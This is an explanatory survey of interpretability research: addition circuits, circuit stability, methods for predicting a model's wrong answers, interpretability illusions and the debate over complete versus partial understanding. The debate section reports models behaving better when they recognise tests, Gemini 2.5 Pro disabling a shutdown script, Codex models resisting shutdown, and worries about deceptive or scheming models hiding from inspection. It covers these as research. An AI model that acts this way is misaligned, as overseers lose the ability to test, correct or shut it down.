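The procedure works for 45 + 55. The tens column sums to 9, so it passes on a carry only if it receives one, and it receives one from the units column. The procedure fails for 445 + 555, where both the hundreds and the tens sum to 9. Whether the answer starts with 1 then depends on the units column, which is three places from the leading digit and too far away for the procedure to use.

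Quirke and Barez found that the network did have a high error on such sums, as did a second network they trained with a different seed, a different training method and a slightly different answer format.

The procedure also implies roughly how often the network fails. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. A carry followed by two 9s therefore starts in a given column with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. A five-digit sum has three columns where it can start, so about 1.35% of random sums should fail if the same procedure produces every answer digit. Quirke and Barez did not work out the procedure for the first two digits, so the figure could be as low as 0.45%. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the network's accuracy as 99%, which roughly matches this estimate.

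The account describes the network's wrong answers less exactly. For 555 + 446, the published procedure gives 0001, whereas the follow-up reports that the network answers 0901. Both get the first digit wrong, but the network evidently also fails to carry into the hundreds, which the procedure should do correctly.

A user who has the account knows which sums to avoid, and they couldn't learn that from a 99% score alone. But a tester who ran 3,000 random sums might find up to 40 failures and notice the pattern without examining the network's internals. Anyone who knows arithmetic would probably test long carries anyway. Quirke and colleagues say they found the weaknesses of their early models by looking at the sums the models got wrong.

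The account is more useful for explaining why obvious remedies failed. Neither more training examples with long carries nor more heads in the single layer reduced the network's error, but a second layer with three heads did. The accurate networks assign each column one of three states: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U if it sums to 9 and so depends on the columns to its right. They then combine the states from left to right, replacing the state so far with the next one if it is U and keeping it otherwise. This rule works for numbers of any length. For 555 + 448, the states are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the answer starts with 1.

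Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. Of these, 27 could add, and an automated search found the same steps in all 27, although different heads carried them out. The steps are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network. However, the detailed causal experiments covered only four of these networks, and some of the maps of which parts did what were incomplete. When the researchers kept only the mapped parts of one network that could both add and subtract, it retained about half its accuracy or less on subtraction. They recovered at least 94% by restoring about ten heads, which the search had missed because the network could do without any one of them.

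The researchers also reused a circuit they had already analyzed, copying the weights of an accurate addition network into a larger network and training it on both addition and subtraction. Most of the resulting networks quickly became accurate at both, but accuracy suffered when the researchers reset the copied weights to their original values every 100 steps. In one network they examined closely, 40 of the 48 copied parts ended up working on subtraction with positive answers, and a part that had only added digits typically learned to subtract them too.

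So the same-weights argument holds only until the next round of training. A circuit that someone has checked may survive further training in a changed form, which they then have to check again. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to large language models, and they cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of magnitude.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the circuits most deserving of broad trust are those that don't depend on subject matter. It describes a language model that uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, converting the month to a number and adding in base 10. A new question of this type is more likely to go through that circuit than it would be if the model had separate circuits for months, weekdays and numbers,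 but researchers would still have to check that it does.

### When the mechanism changes with the input

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asked whether a language model uses one mechanism throughout a task, and whether it does worse when it doesn't. He gave Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion weights, addition problems in 64 types according to the number of digits in each operand. For each type, he estimated the importance of every connection e between the model's components:

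c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L measures performance, and "without e" means that connection e is ablated. He then ranked the connections by importance for each type and measured how well the rankings agreed.

At a moderate threshold for agreement, the types fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Gemma's accuracy also depended on the order. It got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first. Problems with two six-digit numbers were also in a different group from problems with a six-digit number followed by a seven-digit one, and Gemma got 67% of the former right and 22% of the latter.

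A stable mechanism doesn't guarantee correct answers. Accuracy was 94% on two-digit plus two-digit problems and 22% on eight-digit plus eight-digit problems, though both belong to the same group. Sun found that accuracy declines smoothly within a group, as it would if a model repeated the same slightly unreliable step more times, so this kind of failure is at least predictable.

We also need to know which inputs should share a mechanism. Adding parentheses never changes the answer in expressions made only of "not", "true" and "false". Yet the small model phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy dropped by 40% when Sun added them. Once an expression contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently.

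Sun's result is a correlation between measurements of circuits and accuracy on the same types of problem, and the accuracy scores alone show where Gemma is weak. Circuits would add more if researchers could use them without knowing the right answers. *Inside-Out*, a paper on image models, derives two measures from circuits that can be used this way, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards.

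### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested more directly whether a partly understood mechanism helps predict a model's behavior on new inputs. They took internal values that a model uses to answer familiar inputs correctly and checked whether the same values could predict which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs are wrong. Most of the work used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks. For each task, they started from an account of the mechanism that earlier researchers had proposed and made two kinds of unfamiliar prompt.

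| Task | What the model has to do | Internal value | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that isn't repeated | Whether that name came first or second | Names in Chinese; reworded question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price passes each bound | Another currency; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Another language; unusual examples in the prompt |
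| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Position of the chosen option | Options labeled with words; an added misleading option |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded request |

They chose changes that leave the correct way of solving the task intact but make the model less accurate. With Chinese names, for instance, its accuracy on indirect objects fell from 98% to 83%. They then built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and scored each method by AUC-ROC.

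The usual way to guess whether an answer is right is the model's own confidence. If the model gave probability cᵢ to each token i in a set S of its output tokens, the confidence score is

f = (1/|S|) · Σ log cᵢ

S can be the first few tokens of the output or only the tokens that state the answer. Another common method is to train a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt. This doesn't require knowing what those activations do.

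Huang and colleagues proposed two methods that do require such knowledge. One is counterfactual simulation, which works like this for indirect objects:

1. Write down the account. The model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.
2. Find where the model stores this position. A search procedure trains a set of directions in the residual stream, written as a matrix Q, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It looks for directions such that copying only that part of the activations from a source run into a base run changes the base run's answer as the account implies: r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source.
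3. Run the model on the new prompt, and save its answer and the part of its activations that Q picks out.
4. Insert that part into K familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, one at a time, and let the model finish each.
5. Score the new answer by the share of these K runs that give the answer the account implies: f = (1/K) · Σ [1 if run k matches, otherwise 0].

Suppose the new prompt mentions Mary and then John, and the model answers "Mary", the name that came first. If it used the known mechanism, the saved activations should encode "first". Inserting them into a familiar prompt about Alice and then Bob should make the model answer "Alice", whatever it answered before. If this happens in most of the K runs, the answer "Mary" is probably right. If the inserted activations have erratic effects, the model probably produced "Mary" some other way, so the answer is suspect.

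Using many familiar prompts averages over the background b in the formula above, so a match doesn't depend on the details of one prompt. A variant of the score uses the probabilities that the K runs assign to the expected words instead of the count of matches.

The other method, value probing, avoids the K extra runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on the activations that Q picks out, so that it tells apart the values v₁, …, v_m that the internal variable can take (here "first" and "second"). On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's highest probability:

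f = max over i of p(vᵢ)

The score is low when the activations lie near the boundary between two values or far from any value in the familiar data. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are rare when a model is good at a task.

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on the earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. The table gives the AUC-ROC in seven settings and uses the best of four versions of the confidence score.

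| Setting | Model's accuracy, old → new | Best confidence score | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| PriceTag, other currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, unusual examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| RAVEL, other language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
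| MMLU, misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |

With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. On the reworded indirect object question, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.822 on familiar prompts to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. It had evidently learned signs of failure that no longer applied once the wording changed.

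The gap between counterfactual simulation and confidence scores widened with larger shifts. In RAVEL, the prompt includes two example cities, and Huang and colleagues took both from a single country. With two cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation performed equally well, at about 0.93. With two cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score's performance fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

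Confidence scores did as well or better in several tests. They did better on UnlearnHP with longer passages, and they trailed on reworded UnlearnHP requests and on RAVEL in another language by margins within the variation between repeated runs. On familiar MMLU questions they scored 0.810, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their limited knowledge of the task. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and their account includes only what the questions share, which is choosing an option by its position.

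### What the scores do and do not predict

Counterfactual simulation runs the model on the new input, then runs it K more times to judge the answer. A developer therefore can't use it to predict how often the model will fail on a new population, or whether any input will bring out a harmful behavior. Among reliability claims, it helps most with the claim that a particular answer is right.

Testers who have a sample of new inputs but not the correct answers might try to estimate the failure rate from the scores. Huang and colleagues tested only whether the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Estimating the failure rate would also require a given score to correspond to the same chance of error on old and new inputs.

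The balanced test sets make errors look easier to catch than they are in use. If a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, then 80% of its flags are correct when half the answers are wrong. Only about 14% of its flags are correct when 4% of the answers are wrong, as on UnlearnHP with longer passages. A high AUC-ROC helps a developer decide which answers to review first, but most flagged answers may still be correct.

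The new prompts were also only variations on the same task. The same method should solve them, so the known mechanism still applied. The results provide little evidence about inputs for which nobody has an account of what the model ought to compute.

Deciding what the K runs should produce is also difficult. Huang and colleagues infer the expected value of the internal variable either from the new prompt or from the model's own answer to it. Inferring it from the prompt requires knowing which name is repeated, which already gives the right answer. Inferring it from the model's answer avoids this, but then the method checks only that the answer agrees with the internal value. If the model wrongly stored "second" and answered with the second name, the two would match and the wrong answer would get a high score.

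Researchers can use a partly understood mechanism to predict failures only if the part they have found is also the part that breaks. Huang and colleagues compared many candidate locations for the internal values. Values usually predicted correctness better when copying them changed the answer more reliably. But some values in early layers strongly affected the answer when copied and still predicted correctness poorly on new inputs, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

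Huang and colleagues conclude that the features a model actually uses are the most robust predictors of its correctness. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, offer a counterexample to the stronger view that only interventions can explain behavior. They trained small transformers to recognize balanced parentheses under an ambiguous rule, and found they could predict the networks' out-of-distribution behavior by observing them without intervening. The task was a toy one, but it suggests that a correlation inside a network can sometimes be enough to predict its behavior on new kinds of input.

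### Can these interventions mislead?

Counterfactual simulation depends on copying activations along a chosen set of directions, or subspace, from one run to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that this can change the output as the account implies even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace. The copying may activate an otherwise dormant pathway.

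Their toy example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden numbers, which are x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output comes entirely from the third number, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

Suppose a researcher copies the sum of the first two hidden numbers from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, splitting the change equally between the two. The hidden numbers go from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention moved information from the first number, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally zero. The result misleadingly makes it look as if the network stores its input in the first two numbers.

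To detect this, Makelov and colleagues split the copied direction into the part that the next layer ignores and the part that it uses, then repeat the intervention with only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion. They also discuss what extra evidence would show that a subspace is the right one, and don't reject subspace interventions altogether.

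Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the same toy network, copying the third number alone is plainly correct and changes the output from 1 to 5. Copying only the part of that direction that the next layer uses raises the output to just 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the explanation as an illusion. Wu and colleagues consider such cases an ordinary result of how networks represent information.

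Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues looked for the position of the name in the activations inside an MLP. Copying the direction they found closed 46.7% of the logit difference in one case, but changed the model's answer to the expected name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard that as a failure to find the information. When they searched the residual stream instead, the model gave the expected answer about 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues are not neutral, since some of them developed the search method and three worked on the prediction study by Huang and colleagues, but anyone can check the toy calculation by hand.

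The reply doesn't remove the risk for new inputs. If the toy network were changed so that an unfamiliar input gave hidden numbers 7, 0, 5, the output would be 5, because only the third number counts. A researcher who had settled on the first two numbers would copy 7 into a familiar run and get 7. No experiment on familiar inputs would have exposed the mistake, because the first and third numbers were equal on all of them. In counterfactual simulation this mistake would produce a false alarm, since the copied value, 7, differs from the network's correct answer, 5.

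Huang and colleagues' results partly address this problem, because the team measured how well the copied values predicted actual answers on unfamiliar prompts. A subspace that carried the right information only by coincidence should have predicted poorly on prompts where the coincidence no longer held. This evidence covers only the ten kinds of change they tested.

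## The dispute over complete and partial understanding

Huang and colleagues got useful predictions from accounts that cover a small part of what a model does. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to accept partial accounts like these or keep working toward an account of nearly the whole network. The disagreement became public in 2025, when several of them published their views on what the field should aim for.

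### Understanding the whole network

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) defends the most demanding goal, which is to "fully understand how neural networks work". Gao's main argument is that the AI systems that worry him don't exist yet and will probably look very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. He argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. If they only train a model until it behaves well, without knowing why the training worked, they can't say when it will stop working. Gao compares this to fixing a program by toggling settings until it runs again.

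Predicting a network's reliability on new inputs requires less general knowledge than predicting a new model's reliability, because the network's weights stay the same. Knowledge that carries over to a new model with different weights has to be more general, such as knowledge of a mechanism that many networks learn. The addition networks that Quirke and colleagues trained are encouraging, since the accurate ones all used the same steps. However, they were all small transformers, and arithmetic may be unusual in having one efficient method.

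Gao also argues that understanding can settle questions that behavior leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming, which means behaving well in order to pursue hidden aims. Similarly, a programmer who hunts for a bug by printing a few values gets small and possibly misleading clues, while one who uses a debugger sees the program's whole state and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

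Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, had described similar hopes in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), which presented his team's work as a foundation for later goals and named superposition as the main problem to solve first. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. If researchers could undo this and list every feature in a model, they might be able to check that none is used for deception, a hope called enumerative safety. Such a check would support the claim that no input triggers a certain behavior, but one missing feature could undermine that claim.

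As evidence that the field is making progress, Gao compares newer circuits with the indirect object circuit. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each for passing information, or 1,664 channels in total, and it leaves out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues trained models whose parts have few connections to one another, and they can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harder faithfulness test. They ablated everything outside a circuit by replacing it with its average over all the training text, instead of its average over sentences from one template, which would have preserved what those sentences have in common.

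Gao grants that these models were built to be easy to interpret, and that the method itself can't scale to the most capable systems. Neurons picked at random from the whole model are also much harder to understand than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, and to learn from it how to do the next one. He reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also means that nobody yet has the kind of explanation that would provide the benefits he describes.

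A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model, the model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. If the person can take as long as they like over each question, they still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns their answer, which again requires understanding the whole network. If a good argument short of proof is enough, the goal is now a partial account, which the commenter saw no reason to call ambitious. The commenter had once hoped for more from such arguments but cited negative heads and self-repair, in which a network compensates for a part that researchers disable, as practical obstacles. GPT-2 small has both, in its negative and backup name movers.

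### Partial understanding as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, so people have to look inside. He gave up this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written partly in response to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei.

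Nanda now calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because its proponents fault behavioral tests for not giving certainty but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. He suggests that high reliability might mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach that for systems far smarter than people without a major breakthrough. He says he isn't very confident in this forecast, because it concerns research that hasn't happened.

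In his view, interpretability can add a signal whose mistakes differ from those of other methods. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the tests also passes the internal check, 10% still pass both and the second check adds nothing. So a weak check can be worth having, but its value depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the other methods, and nobody can measure this overlap without a supply of dangerous models to test.

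In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers judge their methods by how well they do on a proxy task, which is a concrete task on today's models that tracks some longer-term safety goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first and using complicated ones only if those fail.

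The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the activations as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they had raised m, the share of tests that the model takes for real use.

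The Google DeepMind team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed", since Anthropic's researchers knew very little about what else was going on in the model. The team acknowledges that the vector may have produced the bad behavior instead of uncovering it, because it also contained concepts related to misalignment. They don't think this happened, but someone with a fuller account of the vector could rule it out more firmly.

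The team's second lesson came from sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. Classifiers built on a few such features mostly did not hold up better than ordinary probes on new kinds of input. The researchers had expected them to, because people could see what the classifiers relied on. They cite one partial exception, a study in which these features seemed better for recognizing personal information, though not on English text alone.

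That is a direct test of whether an interpretable method generalizes better, and the results were mostly negative. Huang and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared counterfactual simulation with a probe. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues first used interventions to find the values the model uses for the task, whereas a readable feature may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. For example, ablating the readable feature labeled "cryptographic keys" in GPT-2 small did not repair the failures.

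Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but work less well than steering vectors and probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Sometimes the simple method doesn't involve the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before finishing a series of math problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, and added to the prompt that shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied, but another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change to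 the prompt.

Critics worry that the emphasis on tasks will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who have to beat simple baselines will end up doing whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues instead that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it.

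### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that researchers are studying neural networks at the wrong level. They argue that these networks are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists don't usually explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

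Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller program could do the same job. They expect the explanation to lose the edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often where the risks arise. On this view, a partial account is least informative about the inputs that a reliability claim most needs to cover.

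This objection works well against the hope of reading an explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against an explanation of one behavior, because some behaviors follow a short rule. For example, the rule for carries in the accurate addition networks can be stated in a couple of sentences and works for numbers of any length.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. In one 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Other researchers spent months studying DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components involved in one task, but those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say a decade of such work has yielded roughly nothing,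 and conclude that "we should assume it will not work out". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford post, disputes that with examples of improvements from interpretability, including better image classifiers in 2013 and new network designs that built on the discovery of induction heads. These are gains in performance, however, and provide little evidence about whether anyone can use a partial account of how a model works to vouch for it.

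Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. The steering vector in the Claude audit is a tool of the same general kind, so in practice Hendrycks and Nanda's team recommend overlapping methods.

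The article gives no measurements of how well these methods hold up on new kinds of input. The weather comparison doesn't settle the question either, because forecasters check their models against the real weather every day.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The argument about length assumes that a person has to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, instead wants a formal explanation of a network, a mathematical object that an algorithm can use even if no person could understand it. The algorithm might produce a mechanistic estimate, in which the model's average behavior is deduced from its structure instead of inferred from sampled runs. The algorithm might also flag an input on which the model gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason.

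An explanation of this kind can be as long as the network itself, so it doesn't have to omit edge cases to stay readable. Researchers can also score it by the accuracy of its estimates, without arguing about whether it amounts to understanding. But a person who can't read an explanation has to trust the procedure that found it and the algorithm that uses it. The approach also gives up what Gao most wants, a person who knows why a method works and can foresee what would break it. Whether such estimates can outperform sampling is a technical question that the group has studied mainly in small networks.

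### Guarantees within a stated scope

A proposal from January 2026 tries to get past the argument between the ambitious and pragmatic camps by choosing a different goal, debuggability. The model is large software. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch removes a fault without causing new ones. For a language model, debugging would have three stages:

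1. Localization. Researchers find the mechanism responsible for a behavior, then search a defined set of inputs for cases where the behavior occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the behavior.
2. Intervention. They change the mechanism so that the unwanted behavior disappears throughout that set and nothing else in the set gets worse.
3. Certification. They prove a claim about every input in the set, for instance that a certain subcircuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any of them.

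The proposal explicitly does not aim to prove that a model will never produce harmful output, because there are too many possible inputs. It also allows for several correct explanations of the same behavior, as long as each is exact within its scope.

Certification would improve on testing within the stated set of inputs. Wang and colleagues' tests gave only a statistical bound for their templates, whereas a proof would cover every sentence those templates can generate, tested or not. The proof would guarantee nothing about inputs outside the set. The passages that repeat both names would need their own proof, and someone would first have to think of including them.

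The proposal may require redesigned models, because present-day attention is the main obstacle to automated proof. Researchers also have to define the set of inputs formally, which is easy for sentence templates but much harder for "ordinary requests from the public". A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay suggested that researchers could cover all the relevant inputs with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no explanation that holds for the whole set. These separate explanations might be enough for reliability on the regions they cover, but they give no grounds for extrapolating to a region nobody has explained.

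### What the disagreements are about

Part of the dispute is about what future research can achieve, so two people could agree on every experiment so far and still choose different projects. Google DeepMind's team lists reasons to think near-complete reverse engineering is out of reach, including superposition, self-repair, and the growing use of long conversations and tools, but says it can't rule out success. Gao says full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale the work down without ending it.

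Gao and Nanda's team disagree more deeply about evidence. Gao wants to score an explanation of a model by how much of the model's performance remains when researchers replace everything the explanation leaves out. Nanda's team replies that a perfect score would be wonderful, but that nobody knows what a higher but imperfect score means or how much error is acceptable. They would judge work that aims for complete understanding like any other work, by what it achieves on tasks.

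Neither standard solves the problem of new inputs. If a method beats its rivals on ten proxy tasks, that is evidence for the method in situations like those ten. A faithfulness score is similarly tied to the inputs it was averaged over. It would be more informative to use the explanation to predict how the network will behave on a kind of input that nobody has run yet. Nanda's team accepts this as a proxy task. It suggests, for example, using an explanation to construct inputs that should make the model fail, as Wang and colleagues did with their repeated names.

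Several factual questions would move people from one view to another:

- How much of what makes a model capable sits in the last few percent? In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the time of GPT-4, one participant pointed out that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance at predicting text, if the starting point is a model with its parts averaged out. An account that recovers 90% of performance might then explain only things that GPT-2 can do. The participant guessed that an account would have to recover about 99%. Another replied that the newer model's advantage comes from a few crucial places, and that ablation does some damage of its own.
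- Does the unexplained part contain real structure? The Google DeepMind team notes that larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so at least some of it does. The team suspects that models combine a readable core with a long tail of messy heuristics, and is willing to ignore or put limits on the tail.
- Will dangerous systems resemble present ones? Nanda's team expects that they will if they arrive soon, which favors working on current models. Gao expects large differences, which favors general knowledge. The team answers that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer well anyway.
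- Will models learn to hide from inspection? If developers train a model against an internal warning signal, they may teach it to avoid the signal without dropping the behavior. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks deeper understanding would resist this better, because developers could correct the cause of the problem. Nobody has an account deep enough to test that on a large model.
- Can AI systems do the work? Nanda makes an exception to his pessimism for the possibility that automated researchers will put in the equivalent of thousands of years on interpretability, and says he can't predict the result. If they succeed, people would also have to decide how far to trust explanations that an AI system wrote.

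## Do accounts checked on narrow data hold on new inputs?

An account built and checked on one collection of inputs can support a claim about new inputs only if it still describes the network on those inputs. Several research groups have tested this by building an account on one collection and checking it on another.

An early example of an account failing on new data comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. On one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 strongly suggested that it responds to song titles, or perhaps to the syntax those sentences share. The pattern disappeared on other datasets. *Investigating the Encoding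 of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes these neurons as seeming to encode entirely unrelated concepts on different datasets.

The method returns a list of top sentences even when a dataset contains nothing that the neuron mainly responds to. These sentences may resemble one another because of what the dataset contains, and a reader can easily mistake the resemblance for the neuron's meaning.

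Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every such hypothesis on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons are less prone to the illusion than others. It studied neurons that raise the probability of one particular next word, which should behave alike in any context. Its prompts came from the Pile, a large mixture of datasets, and the prompts that activated each neuron most came from at least two parts of the mixture. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active in only one kind of text.

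### A simplified bracket matcher

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined the same worry for an account of how a network solves a task. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as `( [ ] { } )`, with 20 types of bracket. Every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeded 10 in the 200,000 training sequences.

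The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. They seem to have learned a method much like one that people had written by hand: the first layer works out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues concentrated on the second head. A head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query (q), with a list for each position it could attend to, called the key (k). The attention it gives to position j is proportional to

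exp(q · k_j)

Researchers often look for structure in keys and queries by reducing them to a few dimensions. Friedman and colleagues did this by applying singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors is largest, to keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. They then put the reduced keys and queries back into the network and compared its predictions with the original's. They also tried one-hot attention, a simplification that uses no data, in which the head gives all its attention to the position with the highest score.

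| Test sequences | Original model's accuracy | Reduced to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly all predictions the same as the original's | Close match |
| New pattern, familiar depth | Nearly perfect | Considerable divergence | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Divergence | Slightly more accurate than the original |

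The sequences with familiar patterns were also much shorter than the rest, so Friedman and colleagues split the new patterns by length to separate the effect of length from that of novelty. They found the same kind of gap when they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical values instead of reducing dimensions.

The four-dimensional version underestimated the model, failing on new patterns that the model handled almost perfectly. One-hot attention made the model look better at deep nesting than it is, because it removes a fault in the original head, which sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others. Overestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake for a reliability claim, and here it came from the simplification that had held up on every other test.

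### Why the simplification dropped what mattered

Singular value decomposition ranks directions by the average squared size of the data along them. A feature of size a that is present in a share q of the inputs contributes about q · a² to that average. In an invented example, a feature of size 1 that is always present contributes 1, while a feature of size 3 that is present in one input in a thousand contributes 0.009. An analyst who keeps only the largest few directions will discard the second feature, even though it is three times as large as the first when it appears. A feature that never appears in the sample contributes nothing, so it can't be kept.

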